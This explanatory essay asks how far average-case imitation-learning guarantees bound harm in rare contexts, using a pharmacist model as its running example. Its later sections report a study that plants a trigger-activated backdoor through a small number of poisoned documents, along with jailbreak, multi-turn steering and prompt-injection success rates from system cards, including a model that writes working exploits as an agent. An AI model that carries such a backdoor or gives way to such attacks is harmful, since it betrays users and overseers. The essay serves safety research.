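# Average-case and worst-context guarantees for AI systems that imitate humans

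## What would it mean for an imitator to match a human in every context?

Imitation learning is a family of methods for making a machine act as a particular person or group would. Developers record what the people did in many situations and fit a statistical model to the record. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) counts early self-driving cars and helicopter flight among the applications of imitation learning, and treats text generation by language models as another. These methods suit tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than they can specify.

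Imitation also appeals to some researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI, because a system that does what a careful person would do should be about as dangerous as that person. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, and argue that all six are mistaken.

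The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that training usually maximises average performance, which can leave the probability of rare but very harmful events uncontrolled. An imitator may therefore copy a human very well in ordinary situations but poorly in a situation that hardly ever came up in training.

### Contexts, demonstrators and imitators

A context is everything the imitator receives before it acts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) defines a chatbot's context as the prompt. Foster and colleagues define context as the state of a task at one step. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) defines it as the entire history of actions and observations so far, so no context ever occurs twice. This last definition assumes the least, because a person's behaviour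 may depend on something that happened weeks ago, and a mistake may change everything that follows. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda mention a sales representative who deals with a client by email, a relationship that nobody can restart.

The demonstrator is the human whose behaviour the imitator copies. It is treated as a probability distribution over actions in each context, because people don't always act the same way in the same situation. Cohen and colleagues describe a travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients who want variety. She works by intuition and could not write down the probabilities of her choices. The imitator is the learned system, which outputs its own distribution over the same actions. For a language model, one action can be a whole reply. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and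 the tokens before it.

For example, a hospital might train a model on a pharmacist's past replies to requests for medicines, then let the model answer new requests. Each request is a context, made up of the drug, the dose, the patient's weight and kidney function, the other medicines, and any earlier messages. Each reply either approves the dose or withholds approval, by refusing or by ringing the doctor. The harmful event, *E*, is the approval of a lethal dose, which the pharmacist would never approve. One request in 10,000 involves a rare combination of drugs that can make an otherwise ordinary dose lethal. A pharmacy with 200 requests a day would see that combination about once every fifty days.

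### Training on recorded replies

Each record pairs a context with the action the human took in it. The standard training objective, log-loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to that action. If the imitator gave the pharmacist's actual reply a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. At 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and at zero it is infinite. Training adjusts the imitator's parameters to minimise the total loss over all records. Foster and colleagues study this method, which they call log-loss behaviour cloning, and note that it forms the basis of language modelling. Chatbot developers use the same objective in supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which they fit a language model to expert replies.

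Write *h*(*a*|*x*) for the probability that the human takes action *a* in context *x*, and *m*(*a*|*x*) for the imitator's probability. Even a perfect copy incurs some log-loss, because the human's choice is partly random and no model can predict it with certainty. What remains after subtracting that unavoidable part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(*h*‖*m*) = Σ *h*(*a*|*x*) · ln [ *h*(*a*|*x*) / *m*(*a*|*x*) ], summed over all actions *a*.

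The unavoidable part of the log-loss does not depend on the imitator, so lowering the log-loss lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Zeng and colleagues state that, for a whole dataset, the model with the smallest expected log-loss also has the smallest KL divergence from the expert, averaged over the distribution of prompts in the data.

This objective averages over prompts and weights each action by how often the human takes it, so an action the human never takes has weight zero. The objective therefore penalizes a model that sometimes approves lethal doses only indirectly, because those approvals leave less probability for the pharmacist's real replies.

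### Three measures of divergence

A divergence measures how far the imitator's distribution is from the demonstrator's in one context. KL divergence is one example. Total variation, which is simpler, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio *m*(*a*|*x*)/*h*(*a*|*x*) over all actions, so it depends only on the action that the imitator overproduces most, relative to the demonstrator.

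Two invented contexts show how the measures come apart. In each, the pair of probabilities refers to approving and withholding approval.

| Context | Pharmacist | Imitator | KL(*h*‖*m*) | Total variation | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine request | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.037 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Request for a lethal dose | 0 / 1 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 | infinite |

For the routine request, KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2), which is 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037. This is in nats because the logarithms are natural (one bit is 0.69 nats). Total variation is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The imitator withholds approval twice as often as the pharmacist, so the largest ratio is 2 and the max-divergence is ln 2 = 0.69.

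For the lethal dose, KL divergence is −ln 0.99 = 0.010 and total variation is 0.01. By both measures, the imitator copies the pharmacist better here than in the first context. Yet it approves a lethal dose once in a hundred such requests, which the pharmacist never does. The max-divergence is infinite because the ratio of the imitator's approval probability to the pharmacist's is 0.01/0.

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, place KL divergence and max-divergence in one family, indexed by a number called the order. KL divergence has order 1, max-divergence has order infinity, and the value never falls as the order rises, provided that both distributions keep their places in the formula. That proviso matters for imitation. Training compares the human with the imitator, *h* over *m*, whereas a bound on harm needs *m* over *h*. In the lethal-dose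 context the largest *h*-over-*m* ratio is only 1/0.99, with a logarithm of 0.010, exactly the KL divergence. One of van Erven and Harremoës's examples explains the coincidence: if one distribution is simply the other with some event ruled out, all the divergences from the restricted distribution to the unrestricted one are equal. The pharmacist's distribution is the imitator's with approval ruled out. Moving from KL divergence to a worst-case ratio therefore gains nothing in this example unless the ratio also runs from the imitator to the human.

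A bound on one measure sometimes implies a bound on another. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, whichever direction the divergence is taken in. (van Erven and Harremoës define total variation as twice the quantity used above, so their formula looks different.) For the routine request, this gives an upper bound of 0.14, while the true value is 0.10. A small total variation does not guarantee a finite max-divergence, as the lethal-dose context shows.

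### What each measure implies for a harmful event

The definition of total variation, TV(*x*), gives at once a bound on any event *E* in context *x*:

*m*(*E*|*x*) ≤ *h*(*E*|*x*) + TV(*x*).

The imitator's probability of harm exceeds the human's by at most the total variation. Max-divergence, *D*(*x*), gives a bound that multiplies:

*m*(*E*|*x*) ≤ e^*D*(*x*) · *h*(*E*|*x*).

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) prove the multiplicative bound in one line in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. By definition, the imitator's probability for each action is at most e^*D*(*x*) times the human's, and summing over the actions in *E* preserves that factor. They use the bound to compare a generative model with a "safe" model whose training excluded a given copyrighted work. They measure divergence in bits, so a divergence of *k* bits means a factor of 2^*k*.

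The two bounds differ most where the human's probability is zero. If the human never approves a lethal dose, a total variation of 0.01 still allows the imitator to approve up to one in a hundred requests for one, and the imitator in the table approves them at that rate. Any finite max-divergence rules out these approvals, because it limits the imitator's probability to a fixed multiple of the human's, which is zero.

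A real pharmacist's probability of approving a lethal request is probably not exactly zero, because tired people misread labels. Suppose the pharmacist approves one lethal request in a million. A total variation bound of 0.01 then allows the imitator to approve slightly more than 10,000 in a million, while a max-divergence bound of ln 2 allows two. Cohen and colleagues argue that such ratios matter because people keep truly devastating events very unlikely, so a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. They write that when the demonstrator gives an event probability zero, "there might be an arbitrarily good reason for that".

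The stronger bound is hard to meet because standard language models give every token a probability above zero. If there is a reply the human would never produce, the max-divergence is infinite, whether the model gives that reply a probability of one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Avoiding this requires a further mechanism that removes such replies altogether.

The multiplicative bound is also one-sided. A model that withheld approval from everyone would have a max-divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 on the routine request and zero on the lethal one. It would never approve a lethal dose, but it would be useless as a pharmacist. All these bounds are relative to the human's conduct, so Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert acts optimally.

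### On average, over a stated set, or in each context

The divergence discussed so far applies to one context at a time. A guarantee must also specify which contexts it covers, and there are three main ways to do this.

An average-case guarantee bounds the divergence averaged over contexts drawn from the training distribution. Training with log loss leads naturally to such guarantees. Foster and colleagues prove one under realizability, the assumption that the true demonstrator is among the learner's hypotheses. They compare distributions over trajectories, which are complete runs of contexts and actions, using squared Hellinger distance, another divergence. With *N* hypotheses and *n* recorded trajectories, the squared distance is at most 2 · ln(*N*/δ)/*n* with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million hypotheses, 100,000 trajectories and δ = 1%, that bound is about 0.0004. It applies to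 the distribution of runs as a whole, so runs that contain the rare drug combination count only in proportion to how often they occur.

A broader guarantee bounds the average divergence under every deployment distribution in a stated set. For example, if the hospital opens a specialist ward, it might ask for a bound that holds for any mix in which at most 1 in 100 requests has the rare combination. A per-context guarantee, also called uniform or worst-context, bounds the divergence in each context separately, however often that context occurs.

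Suppose the imitator copies the pharmacist perfectly except on the rare combination, where the total variation distance between them is 0.01. The average distance over training contexts is 0.000001. The largest average over any distribution of contexts that the specialist ward might produce is 0.0001. The smallest bound that holds in every context is 0.01. All three numbers describe the same model, whose error on the rare combination is 10,000 times its average error in training.

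Statisticians have worked out how average-case and worst-context guarantees relate in the neighbouring field of conformal prediction, which turns a model's single guess into a set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability, say 90%. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) warn in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* that the 90% may hold on average even if the sets are far too narrow for the most promising compounds in a drug search. They show that a guarantee at every input is equivalent to a guarantee under every possible reweighting of the inputs. Allowing only the original weighting gives the average guarantee, and allowing a limited class of reweightings, such as one for each of several patient groups, gives a guarantee between the two.

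Likewise, if an imitator's guarantee covers only the training distribution, it is an average-case guarantee. If it covers every distribution, it is a per-context guarantee, because, as *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) points out for prediction sets, those distributions include ones that put all their weight on a single input. Conversely, a bound that holds in each context holds for any mixture of contexts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that separate guarantees for each case are harder to obtain. For example, a separate guarantee for every category of answer makes the prediction sets very large unless each category has many observations.

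The choice of measure and the choice of contexts are separate but interact. If the rare combination has an infinite max-divergence and a training probability of 1 in 10,000, the average max-divergence is also infinite. A finite average max-divergence would therefore rule out lethal approvals in every context with a positive training probability. Low log-loss does not guarantee a finite average, because log-loss controls the KL divergence from the human to the imitator, which is only 0.010 in the lethal-dose context. Whichever measure the developer picks, an average over the training distribution does not cover contexts with a training probability of zero.

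## How much harm can a small average error hide?

The log-loss that a developer sees during training combines the imitator's errors with the human's own unpredictability, and averages both over many contexts. To find out what a low loss implies about lethal approvals, the developer has to separate the errors from the unpredictability and then work out how large the error could be in one rare context.

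### What the log-loss reveals about the divergence

In a single context *x*, the expected log-loss is the sum of *h*(*a*|*x*) · ln[1/*m*(*a*|*x*)] over all actions. Writing 1/*m* as (1/*h*) · (*h*/*m*) splits it in two:

Σ *h* · ln(1/*m*) = Σ *h* · ln(1/*h*) + Σ *h* · ln(*h*/*m*).

The first sum on the right, the entropy of the human's choice, is the unavoidable part of the loss. The second is KL(*h*‖*m*). Averaging over the training contexts gives

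average log-loss = average human entropy + average KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) starts from the same identity, with the next token as the action.

On the routine request, where the pharmacist approves 90% of the time and the imitator 80%, the expected log-loss is 0.362 nats, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.037 is divergence. But a perfect copy of a slightly less predictable pharmacist, one who approved about 88% of such requests, would also score 0.362. If the same request came up thousands of times, the developer could estimate the entropy directly by counting approvals, but long prompts rarely repeat.

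Log-loss can still rank two models on the same data, because the entropy is the same for both, but both could be far from the human.

The entropy of ordinary text is very uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the losses of 77 public language models on recent web text and worked with an entropy range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses a different text and estimates that text's entropy as the lowest average loss among the models tested, about 0.71 bits (0.49 nats) per byte. This estimate in effect assumes that the best model makes no errors. The true entropy can't be higher than that model's expected loss, because KL divergence is never negative, but it may well be lower.

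Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) state in *The Coverage Principle* that, in general, nobody can estimate the KL divergence from samples alone, because it depends on the demonstrator's unknown probabilities. The log-loss only gives an upper bound. They make an exception for distillation, where the demonstrator is another model whose probabilities the developer can read.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pool the predictions of several models and compare the pooled loss with the average loss of the members. The gap between the two also gives a partial lower bound on the members' average divergence, because it is one part of that divergence. The gap does not include errors that all the members share.

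### From the average to a single context

Suppose the developer somehow knows that the average KL divergence is ε. Take a context of probability *p* in which the imitator gives probability *q* to an action that the human never takes. Elsewhere the imitator matches the human exactly. Within this context it keeps the human's actions in their original proportions, so each has probability (1 − *q*) · *h*(*a*|*x*). The ratio *h*/*m* is then 1/(1 − *q*) for every action the human takes, and the divergence in this context is ln[1/(1 − *q*)]. Its contribution to the average is

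*p* · ln[1/(1 − *q*)].

Setting this equal to ε and solving for *q* gives the largest value that the average allows:

*q* = 1 − exp(−ε/*p*).

No other imitator with the same average can do worse in this context, because any further departure from the human would add to the divergence. For ε = 0.001 nats, the formula gives:

| Probability of the context, *p* | ε/*p* | Largest *q* | Harmful actions per million training contexts |
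|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 995 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 952 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.632 | 632 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.99995 | 100 |

The last column never exceeds 1,000 per million, which is ε. This holds in general because ln[1/(1 − *q*)] is at least *q*, so *p* · *q* is at most ε. A small average divergence therefore limits how often the imitator does something the human never would, as long as contexts keep appearing in the same proportions as in training.

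However, a small average divergence places almost no limit on an imitator's errors within a rare context. The rare drug combination appears in 1 in 10,000 requests, so an imitator with an average divergence of 0.001 nats could approve 99.995% of its lethal doses, or about one every fifty days at the pharmacy. The same failure rate is possible across a million different prompts with a combined probability of 0.0001, as long as the imitator fails on all of them in the same way.

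By the same formula, keeping *q* below 1% for the rare combination requires an ε of at most about 10⁻⁶ nats, and keeping it below one in a million requires at most about 10⁻¹⁰ nats. Plausible values for the entropy of web text span 0.074 nats per byte, so measuring a model's loss on web text could not confirm that ε is that small.

If the harmful action is a whole reply, ε has to be the divergence for the whole reply, which is the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens. An average of 0.001 nats per token becomes 0.5 nats over 500 tokens. Then even a context that makes up a tenth of all requests could have a *q* of 0.993. Chen and colleagues note that divergence over whole sequences generally grows with their length. They also construct a simple family of models in which any learner that picks its answer from the family can, with probability at least one quarter, face a divergence of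 at least *H*/(4*n*), where *H* is the sequence length and *n* is the number of examples.

### Missing actions and added actions

KL(*h*‖*m*) weights each logarithm by the human's probability, so it penalises some errors much more than others. If the human takes an action 1% of the time and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 0.082 nats, and it grows without limit as the imitator's probability approaches zero. If instead the human takes the action once in a million times and the imitator takes it 1% of the time, the divergence is 0.010 nats, and it stays close to that however much rarer the action becomes for the human.

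*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model's training loss is infinite if it gives zero probability to any recorded sequence, so it must spread its probability widely enough to cover them all. Giving probability to sequences absent from the data raises the loss only by leaving less for the recorded ones, which produces the term ln[1/(1 − *q*)].

The same work attributes language models' ability to write valid new sentences to this spreading. That seems right but incomplete, because a lookup table of recorded replies would also cover every record without adding anything new. How a network generalizes beyond the records must therefore depend on its architecture and training as well as on the loss.

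*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives an extreme case, repeating an argument by van den Oord and Dambre. If an excellent image model is mixed with white noise, so that a fraction *q* of its output is noise, its log-likelihood per image falls by at most ln[1/(1 − *q*)]. When 99% of the output is noise, that is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the gap between two models can be thousands of nats, so the mixture could still have a higher likelihood than another competent model.

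A low KL divergence gives better protection against omissions. Chen and colleagues prove that, for *N* of at least e, the chance that a random human reply is at least *N* times less likely under the model than under the human is at most KL/ln(*N*/e). With a divergence of 0.001 nats and *N* = 100, that is fewer than 3 human replies in 10,000. This bound helps a developer who wants the imitator to be able to do everything the human does, but a hospital worried about lethal approvals needs to know about actions that the human does not take.

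Reversing the divergence to KL(*m*‖*h*) would give any lethal approval an infinite penalty. But computing it requires knowing how likely the human was to take the imitator's action, and a record shows only the action the human took. This probability is available when distilling from another model, but a pharmacist cannot supply it.

### Contexts that never reach the data

So far ε has been the true average over the training distribution. In practice the developer has a finite sample, which may not include rare contexts. A context of probability *p* is absent from *n* independent examples with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 0.37 when *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *n* is 10,000. A separate test set of the same size has the same chance of lacking the context, and both sets would lack it with probability 0.14. The hospital would need about 46,000 examples to reduce the chance of absence to 1%,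 and even then it would expect fewer than five examples of the rare combination.

A dataset's missing mass is the total probability of the contexts it lacks. *Supplement for “Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning”* shows that with *S* possible contexts and *n* records, the expected missing mass is at most 4*S*/(9*n*). This follows because a context with probability *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* on average, which is largest when *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). If the hospital sees 1,000 kinds of request and keeps 10,000 records, the bound is 4.4%.

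The bound is not very pessimistic. The same supplement constructs a distribution in which every context but one has probability 1/(*n* + 1). With the hospital's numbers, the expected missing mass of this distribution is about 3.7%. The construction also assigns the demonstrator a random action in each context, so with two possible actions, any learner gets half of the unseen contexts wrong on average.

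Real contexts are less isolated than this. The way a pharmacist handles one sedative is evidence of how they handle others, and a network may generalize from one to another. But that inference requires an assumption about how the pharmacist's decisions for different sedatives are related, and records for the first sedative cannot establish that the assumption holds for the second.

With finite data, the expected KL divergence can be infinite even when there is only one context. Chen and colleagues consider a demonstrator who takes some action with small probability. If the action never occurs in the data, the model with the lowest log-loss gives it probability zero, and the divergence is infinite. This has a nonzero chance of happening with any finite number of examples, so the expected divergence is infinite too. A theorem about log-loss training needs a measure that stays finite in such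 cases.

### The log-loss behaviour cloning theorem

Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions *P* and *Q* it is

*D*²(*P*, *Q*) = Σ (√*P* − √*Q*)²,

summed over all outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that share no outcome. For the routine request, it is (√0.9 − √0.8)² + (√0.1 − √0.2)² = 0.020. Some works halve the formula, among them Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, and their values run from 0 to 1. In the version used here, the square of the total variation is at most *D*².

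Given *n* independent trajectories of the human at work, a finite set Π of hypotheses and realizability, the hypothesis with the lowest log-loss satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

*D*²(imitator's trajectories, human's trajectories) ≤ 2 · ln(|Π|/δ)/*n*.

The proof uses the fact that the probability of a trajectory is the product of the human's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities for what happens next. The environment's probabilities are the same under every hypothesis, so minimising the log-loss selects the distribution over whole trajectories that makes the data most likely. Standard results on maximum likelihood then bound the Hellinger distance between this distribution and the true one.

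In the earlier example, with a million hypotheses and 100,000 trajectories, the bound on *D*² is 0.00037. A lemma from the same work shows that the imitator's probability of any event, including a harmful one, is at most twice the human's plus *D*². So if the human never approves a lethal dose, the imitator approves one in at most about 1 in 2,700 trajectories.

Now suppose that each trajectory is a single request. Even if the imitator approved every lethal dose, the rare combination would add only 2*p* = 0.0002 to *D*², which is well within the bound. The theorem can't rule this out with fewer than about 184,000 recorded requests. Guaranteeing that *q* is below 1% takes about 37 million, or five centuries of records at 200 requests a day. Training may well do better than the theorem guarantees, and only lower bounds on the data needed to learn every input can show how many of these records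 are necessary.

#### What the theorem covers

The bound applies to trajectories that the imitator produces by acting on its own in the environment where the human produced the data. This is stronger than a bound on predicting the human's next action in the human's own contexts. If the imitator sends the doctor an oddly worded question and receives an odd answer, it is now in a context that the pharmacist might never have caused. Earlier analyses of behaviour cloning allowed for errors to compound in this way, so the total loss could grow with the square of the trajectory's length. Foster and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole trajectories. For a deterministic demonstrator whose total reward lies between 0 and *R*, they prove that the imitator's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 4*R* · *D*², with no separate factor for length.

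Their experiments partly support this. Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate other neural networks on tasks of varying length. Longer tasks did not noticeably increase the loss of reward in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, but they did in a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute the increase to the expert, which has to be more complex for longer sequences. The imitator always had the same architecture as the expert, so realizability held by design, but nobody can arrange this when the expert is a person.

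If no hypothesis matches the human, the bound gains a term for the distance between the human and the best hypothesis, and more data will not remove it. The bound also grows with the size of Π. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^(16 billion) settings. If each setting counts as a hypothesis, the theorem would give no useful bound until the developer had more than 11 billion trajectories. Foster and colleagues have versions for infinite sets that count only appreciably different hypotheses, and these give useful bounds for some simple models. They describe the question of why neural networks generalise as an active area of research.

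*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the theorem's guarantee is also vacuous for a deterministic expert with continuous actions, such as steering angles. The imitator will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, and Hellinger distance counts a small error the same as a large one. The paper's method therefore adds noise to the expert's actions before fitting the imitator to them.

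The theorem compares the AI with the human as recorded, including the human's mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues study a demonstrator who sometimes acts at random and show that training on the records guarantees closeness only to this noisy demonstrator. Once the error rate per step exceeds roughly one divided by the trajectory length, matching the underlying careful demonstrator from records alone generally requires a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with their length.

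#### Changed environments and chosen inputs

Both sides of the bound refer to the same environment, including the same distribution of opening prompts. If the hospital opens a specialist ward, installs new ordering software or starts serving a different population, the imitator's trajectories come from a new distribution, and the theorem does not apply to it. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) show in *Learning When to Stop* that if the demonstrator meets entirely different contexts in two environments, even unlimited data from the first cannot determine the right actions in the second. Their example is a self-driving car that learns only on dry, sunny roads and then meets a blizzard. An ordinary imitator still has to choose an action, and might attempt a normal turn and crash.

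A person who chooses the input changes the distribution too, even if nothing else about the environment changes. Someone who submits the rare drug combination raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1, a density ratio of 10,000. Multiplying the trajectory bound of 0.00037 by that ratio gives 3.7, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. If the person instead writes a prompt that had zero probability in training, no finite multiple of the average bound applies.

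## Do trained imitators fail in rare contexts, and when does that matter?

A small average error doesn't rule out failures in rare contexts, but a trained network may still do well there. It might apply the pharmacist's caution to drug combinations that never appeared in the records. Only experiments can show whether a network fails in rare contexts, and some of the clearest involve robots and driving software, where failures are easy to see.

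### Robots that copy well and fail

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of imitator on 12 to 200 human demonstrations of one task, picking up a green ball from between two red ones and dropping it in a basket. All four learned the task by imitation alone, though two started from pretrained weights. Cowling measured each model's average difference from the human's actions on 25 demonstrations kept out of training, then ran the models 930 times on a real robot arm.

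Each type of model had a lower held-out error and succeeded more often when it was trained on more demonstrations. But when the types were compared at 200 demonstrations, those with lower errors mostly did worse on the robot (a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success). The model with the lowest held-out error in the study, Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its resting position.

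The scoring explains part of the reversal, because Cowling compared some models with the human over 24 steps at a time and others over as many as 100. Only two types of model were scored over the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, 4.98 and 5.11, but one succeeded in 38% of its runs and the other in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from runs in which the arm never started. In runs where it did start, the success rates were 71% and 73%.

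Testing on held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the human always moved. The demonstrations average about 535 frames each, and only a few of those frames show the switch from rest to movement, so errors there barely affect the average error. But the robot has to make that switch in every run. In the idle frames just before it, the correct action is to stay still, so a model that never starts moving also gets those frames right. When Cowling cut the idle frames from the training data, successes rose from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70, while the held-out error got slightly worse.

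The room was also dimmer during the tests than during the demonstrations. The original Diffusion Policy models started in 16 of 50 runs in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light, so the change in lighting explains some of the failures. The study covers one task on one robot arm in one laboratory, and its exact numbers probably won't carry over to other robots.

As an earlier example of similar failures, Cowling cites 2019 work by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine on causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Suppose the pharmacist flags a request after deciding to ring the doctor, and the flag appears in the training data. An imitator could learn to withhold approval whenever a request is flagged. It would match the records almost perfectly, but it would approve lethal doses when there was no pharmacist to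 set the flags.

### Driving software

Researchers test driving software in two ways. An open-loop test compares the software's planned path with the recorded path of a human driver. In a closed-loop test, the software drives, usually in simulation, and its actions determine its next inputs.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests often rank models differently. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares five models trained by imitation on 400 recorded clips. The model with the best open-loop result had an average error of 0.89 metres, but a different model had the highest closed-loop success rate, 47%. The same model did worst on both tests. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driving software openpilot, longer training on recorded human driving gave the best open-loop error among comparable versions. It also added the most at-fault failures in closed-loop tests, with no clear change in the overall score.

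*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Open-loop tests use situations that the expert reached, whereas in closed-loop tests the software must handle situations that its own actions produced. Open-loop scores also penalise a model for choosing a different but equally good path, so a higher error doesn't always mean worse driving. The disagreement is therefore only partly evidence of hidden failures.

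*LaWanle* (2026) reports that good open-loop results did not carry over to closed-loop driving when researchers tested safety-critical events. Recorded data contain few such events. *WOD-E2E* (2025) collects 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in all, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. At that rate, 1,000 hours of ordinary driving would include less than 20 minutes of them. It also finds that the usual open-loop metrics often don't properly measure how well a system drives in these situations.

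### A planted exception in language models

Researchers can deliberately create a rare context for a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, purely to predict the next token. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write nonsense after a trigger phrase.

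With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote nonsense after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest models even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained existing chatbots, whose earlier training had gone beyond imitation, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The chatbots still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

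These models fit their data, which contained nonsense after the trigger. They failed only by the standard of the ordinary writers whom the developer meant to imitate. The experiment shows that ordinary training can store a separate behaviour for a context this rare, and that a test on clean text would not detect it. In the largest model, even cutting the loss by 10 nats on every poisoned token would have lowered the average training loss by only 0.000016 nats per token. The experiment doesn't show that networks develop exceptions that are absent from their training data.

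This sensitivity to rare examples could also help a developer. If 250 documents can teach a model to write nonsense, perhaps 250 records of the pharmacist's refusals could teach it to withhold approval for the rare drug combination. But the combination appears in only 1 request in 10,000, so collecting those records would take 2.5 million requests, or about 34 years at the pharmacy. Learning to judge drug interactions may well also take more examples than learning to write nonsense.

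### Chatbots under hostile prompts

Developers first train the leading chatbots of 2026 to imitate text, then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The chatbots' failure rates are therefore evidence about trained systems in general, but only indirect evidence about imitators.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares single requests with conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares direct harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests that low-skill attackers had manipulated.

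| Model | Subject | Plain requests handled safely | Steered or manipulated ones handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Child safety | 99.90% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | 100% | 0–2% |

Anthropic measured these figures without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With the system prompt used in its consumer product, the results for steered conversations rose to 94% for self-harm and 100% for child safety. A conversation also offers more chances to fail than a single reply, and the two tests are graded differently. But length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because if each reply independently had a 99.3% chance of being harmless, it would take about 73 replies to bring the rate for a whole conversation down to 60%.

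An attacker can also try repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In internal tests, the model resisted the attack in 99.79% of queries. On an outside benchmark of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for its predecessor. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

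The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, without additional safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed. The observed 78.6% suggests that failures are concentrated in certain scenarios, and an average over all scenarios would hide this.

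A context can be dangerous without hostile wording. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the model 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added prompts known to defeat safeguards. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it, without openly malicious framing, to develop working exploits as an agent. A tester who varied only how hostile the prompts were would have missed this.

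The UK government's testers have had more success with hostile prompts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that they found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, although this now takes much more expert time for some models. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of hostile requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, partly because of new training techniques for robustness.

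### Irreversible harm

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, argued in 2018 that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems, because a single failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. This argument is weaker when people can undo the harm. If a robot arm never moves, for example, its owner can restart it. When losses simply add up, the expected total is proportional to the failure rate. That rate stays low if the system's average divergence from human behavior is small and each context is as common in use as it was in training.

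If one failure is enough to end everything, the system must be judged by its chance of never failing. Suppose a system answers a billion requests. To keep the chance of even one catastrophic failure below 1%, its failure rate must stay below about 1 in 100 billion. Guaranteeing this from average divergence alone would require a divergence of about 10⁻¹¹ nats.

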